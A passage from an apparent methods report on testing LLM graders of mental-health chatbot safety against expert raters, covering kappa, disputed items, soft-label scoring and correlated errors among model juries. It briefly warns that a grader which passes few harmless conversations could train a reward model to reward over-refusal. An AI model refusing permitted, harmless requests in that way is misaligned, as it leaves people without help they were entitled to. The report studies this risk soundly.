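Gemini's 0.75 is also further from human performance than it looks, because the human figure of 0.80 compares the two raters with each other, not with the consensus. The consensus matched one of the two raters whenever they split, so an average rater's kappa with it would be about 0.90. The jury's agreement varied by criterion too. It was 0.97 on whether a reply fails to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether the reply embellishes a delusion.

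The criteria settled at least one question of principle in advance by counting it as a fault to challenge a delusion, although Reese and colleagues cite guidance that encourages clinicians to help patients re-evaluate such beliefs. High agreement shows that a grader can apply this rule, but not that clinicians would accept it.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether simulated counselling conversations were harmful. Two experts with counselling qualifications also judged 100 of them. The researchers dropped conversations on which an expert was neutral, then compared the grader with each expert and with a combined label. Agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa ranged only from 0.33 to 0.39 because most of the conversations were harmful. The counts below follow from the published agreement, precision and recall.

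| Reference | Harmful by this reference | Grader's agreement | Agreement if everything is flagged | Harmless conversations the grader passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 82 of 91 | 86.8% | 90.1% | 4 of 9 |
| Expert B | 67 of 90 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 9 of 23 |
| Combined label | 62 of 86 | 77.9% | 72.1% | 8 of 24 |

The grader's highest agreement rate, with expert A, is its least impressive result, because flagging every conversation would have matched expert A more often. The grader catches most harm but passes fewer than half of the conversations the experts considered harmless, so a reward model trained on its verdicts could easily learn to reward over-refusal.

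Lee and colleagues say the combined label covers conversations that both experts called harmful. Expert A passed only nine conversations, so at least 15 of the other 24 must be splits that count as "not harmful". This is the opposite of the any-objection rule, and some of the grader's 16 "false alarms" may be conversations that one expert also called harmful. In a second check, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the same counselling models' replies, and its judgments matched GPT-4o-mini's on only 41% to 62% of them, depending on the model.

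The third test, in *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), compared three candidate graders with each of two annotators separately rather than with a consensus label, so it didn't have to remove replies on which the annotators disagreed. The annotators, a doctoral student in psychology and a business-informatics student, rated 50 replies to risky requests. The graders' kappas were 0.56 to 0.61 with the business-informatics student and 0.43 to 0.57 with the psychology student. Qwen 3.5 agreed most with both annotators. Agreement differed widely between criteria, which the overall kappas don't show.

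| Criterion | Kappa between annotators | Qwen and business student | Qwen and psychology student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Refers the user to outside help | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Uses a psychological strategy | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fits the user's situation | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

On the last two criteria, the grader agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but that is a very low standard. It was also consistently lenient. On a five-point scale, it scored psychological strategy 0.56 points higher than the business student and 0.94 points higher than the psychology student. Kappa alone does not show the direction of these errors. Barmina and colleagues use the grader only to compare systems and don't claim it is as reliable as a person.

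### What an average can hide

Testing a grader only on items where the experts agree makes it look better than it is. Suppose two graders are each right on 95% of unanimous items, which make up 77.5% of a dataset. On the remaining items, the first grader matches the majority view 80% of the time and the second only 50% of the time. Both would score 95% on a test of only the unanimous items, but 92% and 85% on the whole dataset.

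Barmina and colleagues' data suggest that graders are less accurate in the middle of the scale. The grader was off by an average of 0.26 points when the business student gave a 1 or a 5 for psychological strategy, and by 1.26 points when the student gave a 2, 3 or 4. Dropping neutral verdicts, as in MHSafeEval, therefore probably removes some of the hardest items for the grader.

A test that includes disputed items is still inadequate if it only measures average agreement. Suppose three of five experts judge responses only by direct harm, while the other two also consider whether the user will keep seeking help. The experts disagree only on the 20% of responses where these two frameworks conflict. A grader trained on the majority labels learns the first framework perfectly.

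| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grader and a harm-first expert | 100% |
| Grader and an engagement-first expert | 80% |
| Grader and an average expert | 92% |
| Two experts, averaged over all pairs | 88% |

The grader agrees with the panel more than the panel's members agree with each other, yet it rejects the engagement-first view whenever the two views conflict. It would pass the alternative annotator test with any positive margin, because it beats both engagement-first experts and ties with the other three. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass their test without being aligned with a smaller group, and suggest running the test within each group. That requires at least three ratings per item from each group.

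A smaller team can still report the grader's agreement with each expert separately and count how often it agrees with each one when the panel is split. If it nearly always agrees with the same expert in those cases, it is tilted toward that expert's judgments in a way the average agreement doesn't show.

### Scoring against every expert

When experts disagree about a response, a team can test how well the grader predicts the split in their verdicts instead of choosing one correct label. The grader estimates the probability that an expert would pass the response, and the team uses cross-entropy loss to compare that estimate with a soft label, the share of experts who passed the response.

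Suppose three of five experts pass a response. A grader that gives the response a 0.6 probability of passing has an average log loss of 0.67 against the five votes, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 1.85. A test against the majority label would count both graders as correct and score the second higher because it is more confident.

The method works with panels of two or three experts if the dataset is large. Their vote share on any one response is an unreliable measure of expert opinion, but the errors average out over many responses. Since the loss stays above zero on disputed items, it is more useful for comparing graders on the same data than as an absolute score. A team should also report the loss separately for agreed and disputed items, because a grader that is moderately unsure about everything can have a reasonable average loss without separating disputed items from agreed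 ones.

Many graders output only a verdict. Running a grader repeatedly shows what share of runs return each verdict, but that share measures how much the grader's output varies, which may have little to do with how divided the experts are.

The test a team uses can change which grader it selects. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studied tasks on which several ratings can be correct, and found that the grader chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for this. It also found that the way people give their ratings matters. If an expert considers both "safe" and "unsafe" defensible, forcing a choice between them would record a firm opinion that the expert doesn't hold.

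### Pooling several model judges

Teams sometimes combine several graders in the hope that their errors will cancel out. In one medical evaluation that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, a jury of models had an ICC of 0.47, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians. In *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2024) applied the Dawid-Skene latent-class model to as many as ten small language models, and it beat a majority vote on all three tasks. They first used a few labelled examples to remove judges that did little better than guessing on two of the tasks.

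The gain is smaller when the judges make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which gives their estimate of 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391 and nine judges were worth only 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind helps little, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. That is about 4.9 for the first group and 2.6 for the second.

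Shared errors are most misleading when the judges are unanimous. If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time on a yes/no question, the odds that a unanimous verdict is right are about 2,000 to 1. In the study of nine judges, all nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, though independent errors would make all nine wrong on fewer than one item. If the judges gave the same wrong answer on each of those 51 items, the odds that a unanimous verdict was right were only about 6 to 1. The Dawid-Skene model assumes independence, so it would treat those 51 wrong answers as nearly certain.

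Correlated errors can also lead a latent-class model to give the most weight to the wrong judge. In the psychosis study, kappa was 0.70 between Gemini and Qwen, 0.58 between Qwen and Kimi, and 0.51 between Gemini and Kimi. If we treat these as correlations and assume one shared answer key, the formula from cultural consensus analysis gives competence scores of 0.89 for Qwen, 0.78 for Gemini and 0.65 for Kimi. This rough calculation suggests that a latent-class model without human labels would have given the most weight to Qwen, which agreed best with the other judges, even though Gemini matched the human consensus best.

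Hossain and colleagues found that varying the judges' model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. A team can measure how much the judges' errors overlap if it has expert verdicts on some of the items. It should not count each judge's vote as a separate observation. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. Treating the votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, while treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52, below the threshold.
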